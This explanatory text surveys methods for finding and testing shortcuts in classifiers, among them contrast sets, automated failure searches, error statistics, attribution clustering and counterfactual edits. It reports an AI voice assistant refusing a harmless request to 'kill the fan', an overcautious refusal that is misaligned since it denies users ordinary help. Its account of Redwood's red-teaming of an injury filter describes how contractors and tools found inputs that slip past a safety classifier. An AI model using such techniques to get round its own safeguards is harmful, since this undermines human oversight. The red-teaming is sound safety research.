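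People scored 94.3% on the original reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, so the edits had not made the reviews harder. On one set of reading questions, however, human scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so part of the model's loss there may come from harder questions.

The most striking failure was in a program that analyses sentence structure. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks". If the sentence ends in "with great urgency" instead, that phrase belongs to "demanded". The program scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark but got both versions right in only 17.3% of cases. For a given verb and noun, it usually linked the final phrase to the same word, whatever the phrase was.

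Most edits took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. Gardner and colleagues kept the experts from seeing any model's answers because they didn't want a test that reflected the quirks of one model. As a result, the experts also spend time on examples that the classifier handles well. Gardner and colleagues also warn that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A failure shows that the model's rule is wrong near that example, but not which cue the model relied on. A success doesn't show that the rule is right, since the experts can't try every possible edit.

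### Redwood's injury classifier

People who can see a classifier's output can search for its failures directly. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that tested whether training on failures found this way could make a classifier almost never let a certain kind of failure through.

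Injuries in fan fiction served as the stand-in for a serious failure. A language model reads three sentences of a story and generates the next one. The classifier blocks that sentence if a person or an animal is injured in it, or if it reveals that an injury already mentioned is worse than it seemed. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counts as an injury, including illness and death.

The team fine-tuned DeBERTa, a 304-million-parameter language model, on 166,210 labelled story excerpts. The resulting classifier gives each excerpt a score between 0 and 1 for how likely an injury is. The team set the cut-off at about 0.002, so the classifier blocks a sentence even when it rates an injury as very unlikely. This also blocks about a quarter of the harmless excerpts. Since the language model that writes the continuations can propose another sentence when one is blocked, human raters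 judged the filtered continuations almost as good as the unfiltered ones.

This baseline classifier was already excellent by ordinary standards. The team tested it on 100,033 new excerpts, and it missed two of the 2,447 that contained an injury. In an earlier version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues estimated that the filter reduced the share of continuations with an injury from about 2.4% to 0.003%, or one in 33,000.

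They then attacked the classifier in three ways:

- **By hand.** Contractors wrote excerpts on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit an excerpt if they thought it contained an injury and the score was below 0.05. This added 1,492 training examples.
- **By paraphrase.** GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, reworded the contractors' examples, and the team kept only the versions that the classifier still let through. This added 12,514.
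- **With a tool.** Contractors started from an ordinary excerpt with an injury and edited it until the score fell below 0.05. The web page highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, it listed plausible replacements, ordered by how far each would lower the score. This added 4,904.

Other contractors labelled all these examples and found that many were not failures. Only 21% of the paraphrases in the training set contained an injury, compared with 46% of the handwritten examples and 62% of those made with the tool. GPT-3 had probably often dropped the injury while rewording, and keeping only paraphrases that the classifier accepted made those versions more likely to remain. A search for failures also turns up examples that the searcher has mislabelled, so someone else has to check the labels.

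The team retrained the classifier after each kind of attack. Partway through the handwritten and tool-assisted rounds, they also replaced it with a version trained on the examples collected so far, so the contractors had to look for new weaknesses. For the final comparison, they removed one ordinary excerpt from the training data for each attack example they had added, so that every classifier was trained on the same amount of data.

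| | Baseline | After all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to find a failure with the tool (95% interval) | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |
| Minutes to find a failure without the tool (95% interval) | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| Injuries missed in the ordinary test, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |

The final classifier also caught most of the examples that had fooled earlier versions. The examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well against the earlier versions, so retraining had fixed some failures without introducing many new ones.

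### The team's second thoughts

In September 2022, Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the project had fallen well short of its goal and that the team's first blog post about it had been too positive. Retraining had not reduced the rate of failures on ordinary excerpts, and the final classifier still made blatant mistakes. Using the tool, a colleague took about 40 minutes to write a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave a 0.10% probability of an injury.

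The classifier had barely learned from the attack examples. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, it still classified more than 99% of the tool-made validation examples as harmless, although most of them contained injuries. Any improvement appeared only as small differences between very low scores.

Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier detecting telltale signs of the attack examples and blocking similar text more readily. This would be a shortcut that used the contractors' way of writing as its cue. He suggested retraining in many small rounds, because once the classifier blocks everything that looks like an attack, contractors have to write examples that look like ordinary stories. He also suggested rewarding contractors for the clearest injuries, because the team had told them to push the score as low as possible and they had responded with borderline cases,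 such as a remark implying that someone had slit a throat the day before.

Quintin Pope, a reader of the post, found that GPT-3 recognised the exploding eyes as an injury when he asked it to go through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that this was unsurprising, since the attack had targeted a different model. He cared about how easily someone can find a failure in a model by attacking that same model. A developer who changes the model therefore has to repeat the search, because the old model's failures are weak evidence of how the new one will fail.

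### Search time as a measure of robustness

The ordinary test could not have shown whether retraining helped. Each of the four classifiers compared missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries, and a difference of one miss could easily be due to chance. If retraining had halved the miss rate, the team would have needed about 46 misses by the old classifier and 23 by the new one to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level. At two misses per 100,000 excerpts, finding that many would have required labelling about 2.3 million excerpts.

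Search time, meaning how long people take to find a failure, takes much less work to measure. If failures turn up at a steady rate, the same standard requires finding about 33 failures in each classifier. At 13 minutes per failure for one classifier and 26 for the other, this takes around 21 hours. Search time is also more relevant when a single failure would be serious, because people who are trying to break a classifier reach inputs that ordinary data almost never contain.

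The measure depends on who is searching, with what tools and for what reward. In their main comparison, Ziegler and colleagues randomly assigned each contractor a classifier each day without revealing which one it was, so differences in skill should have evened out. In an early trial without these precautions, one contractor found a failure every 20 minutes with the tool and only one in three and a half hours without it, which suggested a tenfold gain. In the later measurements, the tool made contractors 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast.

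A longer search time does not show that a classifier is safe. It may have become harder to break with the searchers' methods but no harder to break with others, as Ziegler suspected of his own classifier. Even 26 minutes of searching is very little for someone with a reason to get past the filter.

### Searches by generative models

People who search for failures spend much of their time thinking of new inputs, and a language model can take over that work. In AdaTest, which Ribeiro and Lundberg published in 2022, a language model proposes test inputs and a person judges whether the classifier's answers are right. According to a 2024 survey, *LLM-based NLG Evaluation*, users of AdaTest were five to ten times more effective at finding bugs.

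*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) presents AdaTest++, an extended version of AdaTest, and demonstrates it on a sentiment classifier. Within the topic "professions", the user had reached the narrower topic "sanitation work". The classifier got four of the six test sentences collected there wrong because it treated the jobs themselves as negative. To write a challenge set that tests for this failure, someone would have to think of sanitation workers first, but an AdaTest++ user can start from "professions" and follow the suggestions. The user still decides which topics to pursue and what the right answers are.

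Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, automated the whole search for image classifiers. Their program starts from a labelled test photograph and works in five steps:

1. A captioning model describes the photograph in words.
2. A language model changes one aspect of the caption, which can be the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the type of picture (a sketch instead of a photograph, for example).
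3. A filter discards the edit if it is too close in meaning to the correct label.
4. An image generator changes the photograph to fit the new caption and keeps the rest as similar as it can. Another filter discards the result if the change in the picture doesn't match the change in the caption.
5. The classifier labels both pictures, and the drop in accuracy across many such pairs measures its sensitivity to that kind of change.

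ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, correctly labelled a test photograph of a dog sled. Changing the breed of the dogs with LANCE showed that the prediction depended heavily on the breed. A developer who reviewed only the classifier's errors would never have looked at this photograph, because the original label was correct.

LANCE doesn't need people to label the new pictures because it assumes that the correct label has not changed, but its check on the label covers only the caption. If the image generator spoils the sled while replacing the dogs, the classifier may be right to change its answer, and LANCE would still count an error. Someone should inspect a sample of the pictures before trusting the measured drop in accuracy.

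More recent programs use information about the classifier to decide what to change. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes an input in a way whose effect on the correct answer is known in advance. The method estimates which words contributed most to the model's answer and uses these estimates to choose its edits. The failures it found included over-reliance on names and on keywords typical of a topic. These are the same sort of cue as "nobody" in the older language inference datasets, so specialised language models still had the problem in August 2026.

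Searches of whole applications find a wider mix of faults. *STELLAR* (2026) tested an application called NaviQA-II and found failures ranging from broken connections and faulty retrieval to misread wording. A domain expert considered the types realistic and most of the failures severe, but some, such as broken connections, are not shortcuts. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) tested a car's voice control built on GPT-5. When a user asked it to turn off a reading light, shut down the climate control and "kill the fan", it refused to answer. The testers think that "kill" made the request look malicious. That is plausible, but the request also contained two other commands, and the testers report no trial that replaced "kill the fan" with "turn off the fan".

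### How common is a failure that a search has found?

These searches can prove that errors exist, but they can't show how often errors occur, because none of them takes a random sample of the inputs that the classifier receives in use. LANCE keeps every picture that passes its filters, whether or not the classifier errs on it, but all of those pictures are edited. Redwood's contractors deliberately looked for failures, and the web page they used accepted only examples that a given classifier got wrong, so that classifier's error rate on those examples was 100%. Among ordinary continuations, a person reading at random would have needed to check about 33,000 to find one failure.

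Challenge sets have a milder form of the same problem. Half the pairs in HANS are conflict examples, and BERT scores about 55% on the whole set. In MNLI, only about one in nine of the pairs with complete word overlap is a conflict example. With that mix, BERT would score about 88% if its accuracy on each type of example stayed the same. The 88% figure is closer to what a user with data like MNLI's would experience.

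To estimate how much harm a type of failure $k$ does in use, a developer needs two numbers:

$$P(\text{error of type } k) = P(k) \times P(\text{error} \mid k).$$

A challenge set can estimate how often the classifier fails on a type of input, but only a random sample of real inputs can estimate how common that type is. Suppose the company's classifier mislabels 90% of the non-urgent messages that contain "immediately". These make up 25 of every 1,000 messages, so they cause errors on about 2% of all messages. After the new web form adds the word to every message, they make up 500 of every 1,000, and the errors rise to 45%. A search would have found the same failure before and after the change, because the classifier is the same.

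How often an error occurs matters less when someone benefits from it. An attacker trying to get past a filter for prompt injection (text written to make an AI system disobey its operator) needs only one way to fool the filter that works repeatedly, and will use it as often as possible.

The mix of failures a search finds is no more representative than their number. Redwood's contractors found simple tactics that worked and repeated them, while the researchers, who used other tactics, found more direct injuries with the same tool. *ProbeLLM* (2026), another automated search, groups the failures it finds and reports that models with higher error rates had more groups, with a correlation of 0.86. The paper presents this as evidence that weaker models fail in more varied ways, but a larger set of failures tends to split into more groups anyway. If 15 of 20 failures collected by the company's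 staff contain "immediately", the word may be the cue, or the staff may have kept trying it because it worked the first time.

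## How is a set of failures turned into a named shortcut?

Methods for naming a shortcut start by looking for features that the errors share and the correct cases lack. Finding "immediately" in 15 of 20 failures, for example, doesn't show that the word caused them, because most of the correctly classified messages might contain it too.

### Comparing errors with correct cases

Suppose the invented company takes a random sample of 1,000 messages from a week of use, checks the classifier's labels by hand, and finds that 60 are wrong.

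| | Errors | Correct cases |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "immediately" | 45 | 94 |
| Does not contain it | 15 | 846 |

The word is in 75% of the errors and 10% of the correct cases. The odds ratio puts this difference into one number. Among the errors, the odds of finding the word are 45 to 15, or 3. Among the correct cases they are 94 to 846, or 1/9. So the odds ratio is

$$\frac{45/15}{94/846} = 27.$$

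The word "the" might appear in an even larger share of the errors, 55 of 60. But if it also appears in 862 of the 940 correct cases, its odds ratio is about 1, so it doesn't help explain the errors.

The staff can also read fewer cases if they use the odds ratio. If they read all 60 errors but only 100 randomly chosen correct cases, they should find the word in about ten of the correct cases, which again gives an odds ratio of $(45/15)/(10/90) = 27$. This doesn't work for errors found by a deliberate search, because they are not a random sample.

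The staff should also check which kind of error the classifier made. If it treats "immediately" as a sign of urgency, nearly all of the 45 errors should be non-urgent messages that it marked as urgent. If half of them were urgent messages that it missed, the word would be a poor explanation despite its odds ratio.

Words that occur together are harder to separate. If the web form ends every message with "please confirm immediately", "confirm" gets almost the same odds ratio as "immediately", and a ranking of single words lists the same cause several times. *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a method called PREMISE, which looks for combinations of words that distinguish errors from correct predictions. It chooses a small set without repetition using the minimum description length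 principle, which prefers the patterns that allow the shortest total description of the data. PREMISE would report the phrase once, but it couldn't determine which of the three words the classifier responds to.

### Why thousands of words need a correction and a second sample

A program can compute an odds ratio for every word in the sample, but some words will score highly by luck. If a word occurs in five of the 1,000 messages and has nothing to do with the errors, the probability that at least three of those five messages are among the 60 errors is about 0.0019. If the sample contains 2,000 such words, about four of them will appear in at least three errors by chance. A word in three errors and two correctly classified messages has an odds ratio of about 25, almost as high as that of "immediately".

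A significance test separates the two. If "immediately" were unrelated to the errors, only about eight of the 139 messages containing it would be errors, but 45 are. However, the usual 5% threshold is too lenient when the program tests thousands of words. With 5,000 unrelated words, up to 250 would pass on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.00001. The lucky word, with a p-value of 0.0019, fails this stricter test, while "immediately" passes easily.

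The correction requires a count of the tests. In practice, the staff read the errors and try a word, then a phrase, then the length of the message, and nobody knows how many ideas they have dropped. The odds ratio of the top-ranked word is also likely to be too high, because the ranking favours words whose link to the errors is inflated by chance in this sample. A second random sample solves both problems if the staff write down one hypothesis before looking at the new messages and test only that. The chance that any of the four words that stood out by chance would repeat its result, at the same frequency, is below 1%.

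### Statistics on words and labels

The training data offer a second place to look. Instead of asking which words go with errors, a developer can ask which words go with a label, which requires no trained model at all. A common measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word $w$ and a label $y$ occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, y) = \log \frac{p(w,y)}{p(w)\,p(y)} = \log \frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}.$$

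PMI overrates rare words. In the company's training data, "immediately" has a PMI with "urgent" of $\ln(0.95/0.5) \approx 0.64$. A word that occurs in only four messages, all of them urgent, has a PMI of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and ranks higher. Local mutual information (LMI) corrects this by multiplying by the share of examples in which the word and the label occur together:

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w, y) = p(w,y)\,\log \frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}.$$

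Now "immediately" scores $0.475 \times 0.64 \approx 0.30$ and the rare word scores $0.004 \times 0.69 \approx 0.003$. The word that could influence hundreds of training examples therefore ranks first, with a score about 110 times higher. Such counts are enough to identify the negation words associated with contradictions in NLI datasets, and the same ranking can find trigger words in a prompt-injection filter's training data.

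Like *UNMASK*'s formula, LMI ranks legitimate words such as "outage" highly, and it can't show which words the classifier uses. The two word lists are more useful together, because a word associated with "urgent" in the training data and with false alarms in use is a much stronger candidate for a shortcut than a word on only one list.

### Cues that no single word carries

A classifier can rely on a topic even when each of its words is too rare to stand out. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which most training reviews that mention food are positive. The classifier then labels a negative review of a "Thai steak" as positive, although that phrase never occurred in training. The cue's name is "food", which would not appear in a list of suspicious words.

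To find such cues, the team had ChatGPT list the concepts in each text, took the most frequent ones, and kept those that should not affect the label. ChatGPT then went through the texts twice, marking which ones contained each concept, and the team kept only the examples where both runs agreed. On restaurant reviews that people had already marked for mentions of service, ChatGPT matched the human labels 90.4% of the time.

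The team's measure of bias compares accuracy with and without the concept, separately for each label. Let $\Delta_1$ be the accuracy on positive texts that contain the concept minus the accuracy on positive texts that don't, and $\Delta_0$ the same difference for negative texts. With two labels,

$$\text{Bias@C} = \Delta_1 - \Delta_0.$$

Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of both positive and negative film reviews that don't mention music. If it is right on 95% of the positive reviews that mention music and 83% of the negative ones, the bias is $5 - (-7) = 12$ points. If reviews that mention music were just harder to classify, accuracy would fall on both labels, and the two losses would largely cancel in the subtraction.

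The real figure for music was close to this. DistilBERT, a small language model that the team fine-tuned on IMDB film reviews, had a bias of 12.07 points for music, 3.70 for acting and 2.51 for comedy. The team then removed the negative reviews that mentioned a given concept and trained again. The bias rose as expected for acting, to 8.69, and for comedy, to 5.14, but fell to 8.25 for music. The imbalance in the data is therefore only a rough guide to how much a trained model relies on a concept.

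The measure also can't distinguish a shortcut from reviews that are inherently hard to classify. Negative reviews that mention music may praise the soundtrack of a bad film, which makes them harder to classify and produces the same pattern.

### Attribution maps and their clusters

All the methods so far compare inputs and outputs. Attribution methods instead estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the classifier's output. For an image, the result is a heatmap over the pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, used, works backwards through the model and divides the output $f(x)$ among the pixels so that their scores $R_p$ add up to it:

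$$\sum_p R_p = f(x).$$

They applied it to an older type of image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. The classifier recognised horses well, but for some pictures the heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, far from any horse. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag there, a line of text saying where the picture came from. Pictures of other things hardly ever had one. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

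An analysis of errors would probably have missed this shortcut, because the tag led the classifier to the right answer on the test set and hardly any tagged pictures lacked a horse. Attribution maps can reveal a shortcut in correct predictions, which is their main advantage over the odds ratio.

Looking through thousands of heatmaps is slow, so the team automated part of the work in a procedure called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy:

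1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of a class.
2. Cluster the heatmaps by similarity. Large gaps between the eigenvalues in this calculation suggest that the classifier has several distinct ways of recognising the class.
3. Plot the clusters, have a person look at pictures from each one, and name what the highlighted regions have in common.

For horses, this gave four clusters. The classifier used the horse and its rider in one, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and the source tag in the other two, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones.

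SpRAy also found a shortcut in a second model, a pretrained neural network that the team had fine-tuned on the same photographs. The network accepts only square inputs, so the team had padded the edges of pictures that weren't square. In aeroplane pictures, the padding was mostly plain blue, continuing the sky, and the network had learned to use it. The team had already looked through this network's heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this. A strip of blue at the edge of one picture is easy to ignore, but SpRAy made the pattern noticeable by grouping many pictures whose heatmaps were bright at the edges.

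### Grouping errors by what the inputs mean

Errors may also share a feature other than a word or a fixed region of a picture. To find it, a program can group the inputs by their *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent them internally. Inputs with similar content have similar embeddings, so a cluster with an unusually high error rate may indicate a systematic failure.

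*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) calls such a group a slice if the classifier does badly on it and a person can recognise what its members share. The method first embeds every input with a model such as CLIP, which places pictures and text in a shared space. It then fits a statistical model to the embeddings, the correct labels and the classifier's predictions together, so that each group contains similar inputs with similar errors. Finally, it describes each group using phrases that lie close to it in the shared space. The paper's example is a bird detector trained on photographs in which birds and sky usually appear together, which gives false alarms on skies without birds, a group that a short phrase can name.

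To measure how often this works, the team built 1,235 test cases, each with a dataset, a classifier and at least one slice on which the classifier was known to fail. Domino found the known slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced its exact name in 35%. In some of the other cases, it may have found a real weakness that the team hadn't planted, so the team also used simulated classifiers whose errors outside the known slice were random.

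The test cases also show that a slice of failures does not always come from a shortcut. The team planted three kinds of failure. Some slices were rare in training, some had many wrong labels, and in others the label was correlated with a second feature. Only the last kind points to a shortcut. If a classifier fails on photographs taken at night, it may have seen too few of them. The remedy is then to add more night photographs of every kind, since there is no correlation with a particular cue to break. To distinguish these causes, a developer has to count how often the feature occurs in the training data and with which labels.

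### Descriptions written by language models

For text, a language model can read a group of errors and describe what they share. Menon and Srivastava (2024), in *DISCERN*, built a procedure around this idea and used the descriptions to write new training data:

1. Cluster the validation examples (labelled examples kept out of training) by their embeddings, and keep the clusters whose error rate is above the classifier's average.
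2. Give the examples in a cluster to a language model, the explainer, and ask for a short description of what connects them.
3. Have a second language model, the evaluator, check which examples inside and outside the cluster fit the description. The explainer revises the description until it fits more than 80% of the examples inside and less than 20% of those outside, in at most five rounds.
4. Ask a language model for new labelled examples that fit the description, add them to the training data and retrain. Alternatively, use the description to pick real unlabelled examples for people to label.

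Step 3 repeats the comparison between errors and other cases, but on a sentence instead of a word. *UNMASK* goes further by making its descriptions executable, so a program can check them on every input.

One cluster from AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, contained reports on a judge rejecting an internet law, the regulation of internet telephony and cities that wanted their own broadband networks. The explainer first described them as science and technology articles about legal and regulatory challenges in the internet and technology sectors. The final version described legal and regulatory issues in these sectors that are debated in news articles. Menon and Srivastava consider "debated" more precise, but the difference is slight. Both versions identify a subject on which the classifier fails, but not the cue that misleads it. The classifier may have learned that words like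 "judge" and "federal" indicate another topic, but someone would have to propose and test this explanation.

In a study with 24 participants, those who read a description of a failing cluster correctly judged whether new examples belonged to it 79.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those who saw only examples from the cluster.

The descriptions helped less with retraining. The table shows DistilBERT's accuracy on the three datasets before and after adding 1,000 generated examples.

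| Source of the new examples | Question types (TREC) | News topics (AG News) | Sentiment of Covid tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Examples from the cluster, no description | 78.0% | 80.7% | 48.1% |
| First description | 79.0% | 81.0% | 48.6% |
| Revised description | 79.2% | 83.4% | 49.1% |

On the question dataset, generated examples raised accuracy by almost 20 points without any description of the errors, and the revised description added about one more point. Describing the errors made a statistically significant difference only on news topics. Menon and Srivastava measured accuracy on the same validation set from which they had drawn the failing clusters, so the gains on new data could be smaller.

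These experiments used GPT-3.5 as the explainer. With GPT-4, the first description did better than the revised one on the questions (81.1% to 79.6%) and almost as well on the news. A stronger model may need less correction, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old.

### Finding a shortcut without naming it

A developer might remove a shortcut from the classifier's internal representation without naming it. In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) start from held-out examples that the classifier labels with high confidence. For each label, they collect the examples that receive it correctly and the examples from other classes that receive it wrongly. They reason that whatever leads the classifier to treat both groups alike can't be what defines the class.

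They then search the embeddings for a small number of directions, the columns of a matrix $A$, that are enough to reproduce these answers. The projection

$$s = A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top v$$

keeps only the part of an embedding $v$ that lies along those directions. The search adjusts $A$ until the classifier's last layer gives the same label to $s$ as it gave to the full embedding, while keeping $s$ close to $v$. Afterwards they retrain only the last layer, so that it classifies the full embeddings correctly but does badly when it has only $s$.

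This can capture cues that are hard to put into words, such as a pattern in a few pixels, but nobody can inspect the result. In the company's case, the classifier might wrongly mark as urgent a message that mentions an outage which ended yesterday. Because this message shares the word "outage" with messages that really are urgent, the method could treat useful evidence as a shortcut. A person would notice the mistake if the shortcut had a name, but can't recognize it from a direction in an embedding. People also can't write counterexamples against a cue that has no description.

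### Auditing the dataset

Developers can also look for suspects before they train anything. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, rank the recorded attributes of a medical dataset, such as the patient's age or the hospital, by two measures. *Utility* is the mutual information between an attribute $A$ and the label $Y$,

$$MI(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A),$$

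where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is the amount by which knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. *Detectability* measures how well a model can recover the attribute from the input itself. An attribute is a risk only if both are high, since a classifier can't exploit a hospital's habits unless the image gives the hospital away. The two measures correspond closely to the predictivity and availability of Hermann and colleagues.

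To estimate detectability, the team trains a separate model to predict the attribute from the input. If the disease changes how the image looks, this model could predict the attribute by detecting the disease. In that case, the team trains one model on healthy cases and another on diseased cases, so that neither can use the disease to predict the attribute.

The procedure, called G-AUDIT, gave these results on ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 training images of skin lesions, with the task of separating malignant lesions from benign ones:

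| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three highest-ranked attributes describe how the image was made, not the patient. The team had resized all the images to the same dimensions before the audit, so the models had no direct access to the original height and width. The models probably relied on traces of the camera or the clinic, since cameras and clinics differ in how many malignant lesions they contribute.

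The team tested how much a utility of 0.05 could affect the classifier's performance, on a scale where 1 means that the attribute determines the label. They added an artificial, perfectly detectable mark to the images, gave it the same utility as the real attribute, and reversed its relation to the label in the test set. The classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, fell by about 0.2. This is roughly the worst case, because real attributes are less detectable and their relation to the label seldom reverses completely.

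In intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature reading. A model that predicts deaths could base its predictions on which measurements the staff chose not to take.

In a test with known answers, an earlier version of the method, *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably picked out nearly invisible artefacts in medical images. Its developers checked the results against hundreds of trained models. But an audit can rank only recorded attributes. It would have missed the source tags on the horse pictures unless the dataset had a column for them. Like the word statistics, an audit can't show what a particular classifier uses.

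### Missing names and wrong names

People looked at the right heatmaps for the aeroplane pictures and still missed the padding. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested systematically how common this is. They added artefacts to training images, confirmed that the resulting models relied on them, and checked whether several kinds of explanation would reveal an artefact to someone who didn't know what to look for. The explanations did poorly, especially when the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. A heatmap can show that the background mattered, but a viewer who sees it highlighted will think of grass or water before blur.

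They also found that attribution maps sometimes made the opposite error and highlighted an artefact the model did not rely on. A developer who trusted such a map would write counterexamples against a shortcut that doesn't exist.

Descriptions from language models carry a similar risk, because a wrong description is as fluent as a right one. In DISCERN, the median error rate in the failing clusters of Covid tweets was 72.7% before retraining. Retraining on new examples generated without a description lowered it to 31.0%, but examples generated from the explainer's first description lowered it only to 40.9%. Examples generated from the revised description lowered it to 27.8%. On the question types, examples from the first description also did slightly worse than examples generated without one. The first descriptions presumably fitted too many examples outside the cluster, so the generated text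 missed the actual problem.

Some methods find shortcuts where there are none. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 toolkit that combines several methods for detecting shortcuts in medical image embeddings, tested those methods on data without any shortcut. Three reported a shortcut every time, at every embedding size tested, and two more did so at larger sizes. The toolkit's developers advise against relying on any one of these methods when embeddings are high-dimensional and look for agreement between methods instead, but agreement is weak evidence when the methods always report a shortcut.

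Developers can run a similar check on their own data. The company's staff could pick 60 of the 1,000 messages at random, treat those as the errors, and rerun the whole procedure, repeating this several times. No shortcut caused these random "errors", so any name the procedure produces for them is a product of the method. If it produces convincing names for most of the random sets, the name it gave for the real errors deserves no more trust than those.

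## How can one prove that the classifier uses the named feature?

A named feature, such as the word "immediately", is only a hypothesis about what the classifier uses. The word may be correlated with the label "urgent" in the training data, but the classifier may ignore it because the rest of the message is enough to decide. The word may also be too rare to have affected training.

Finding out requires changing the word and checking whether the classifier's answer changes. If a feature can't be edited, such as how aggressive a tumour looks on a microscope slide, the alternative is to compare only cases in which that feature is the same.

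### Removing the cue and keeping the rest

Suppose the company's staff take the message "No need to answer immediately, any time next month is fine" and change it to "There is no rush to answer, any time next month is fine". The message is no more or less urgent than before, so a classifier that uses its meaning should barely react. If the probability of "urgent" falls from 0.90 to 0.20, the change is

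$$\Delta p = p(\text{urgent} \mid \text{edited}) - p(\text{urgent} \mid \text{original}) = -0.70.$$

A single pair proves little, because the edit changed other words too. With $n$ pairs, the staff can compute the average change $\overline{\Delta p}$ and the standard deviation $s$ of the changes, and apply a paired t-test:

$$t = \frac{\overline{\Delta p}}{s/\sqrt{n}}.$$

The further $t$ is from zero, the less likely it is that the average change is due to chance. Each message is compared with its own edited version, so differences between messages in topic or length don't distort the result.

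*UNMASK*, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, automates the whole process, from guessing cues to testing them. For natural language inference, it works as follows:

1. **Propose cues.** GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels. For each batch it suggests up to five surface patterns, and for each pattern it writes a line of code that returns true or false for any input.
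2. **Check the code.** A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the description, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty lines. Removing failures and duplicates reduced 625 candidates to 172.
3. **Filter by statistics.** The program tests each cue against each label on 70% of the examples, with a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. A cue that passes must pass again on the other 30%, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both times. The ten cues with the best combined score for odds ratio, coverage and precision go forward.
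4. **Look at conflict examples.** The program checks whether the classifier chooses the cue's label more often when the cue is present but the correct label is a different one.
5. **Edit.** GPT-4o rewrites examples so that the cue disappears and the correct label stays the same. The code from step 1 confirms that the cue has gone. Qwen3-32B then labels the new text without being told the intended answer, and the program rejects the edit if the two disagree.
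6. **Decide.** The cue counts as used if removing it lowers the probability of its label by more than three percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

One full run cost about $10 in fees for the language models.

### What the edits confirmed

Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pretrained version of BERT. Both models date from before 2020, but earlier research had established which shortcuts each one uses, so the results could be compared with those findings. After the models were fine-tuned on MNLI, the edits confirmed that BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six. They confirmed the same cues with all three random seeds. The average changes in the table are in percentage points and appear to be BERT's, since RoBERTa's were under three points for the cues that only BERT used.

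| Cue | Goes with | Odds ratio | Average Δp | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| More than half of the shorter sentence in common | follows | 3.18 | −13.2 | yes | yes |
| Over 40% of all distinct words in common | follows | 3.08 | −11.4 | yes | yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
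| Negation in the second sentence | contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| A word like "never" or "nothing" in only one sentence | contradicts | 5.58 | −8.6 | yes | yes |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | contradicts | 8.05 | −10.1 | yes | no |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 | yes | no |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | contradicts | 3.35 | −6.7 | yes | no |
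| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | no | no |

Ranking cues by odds ratio barely predicts which ones a model uses. The cue with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, is the only one that failed the edit test on both models, while negation has the lowest and passed on both. All ten cues had passed step 4 on both models, so conflict examples alone would have suggested that RoBERTa used four cues that the edits did not confirm.

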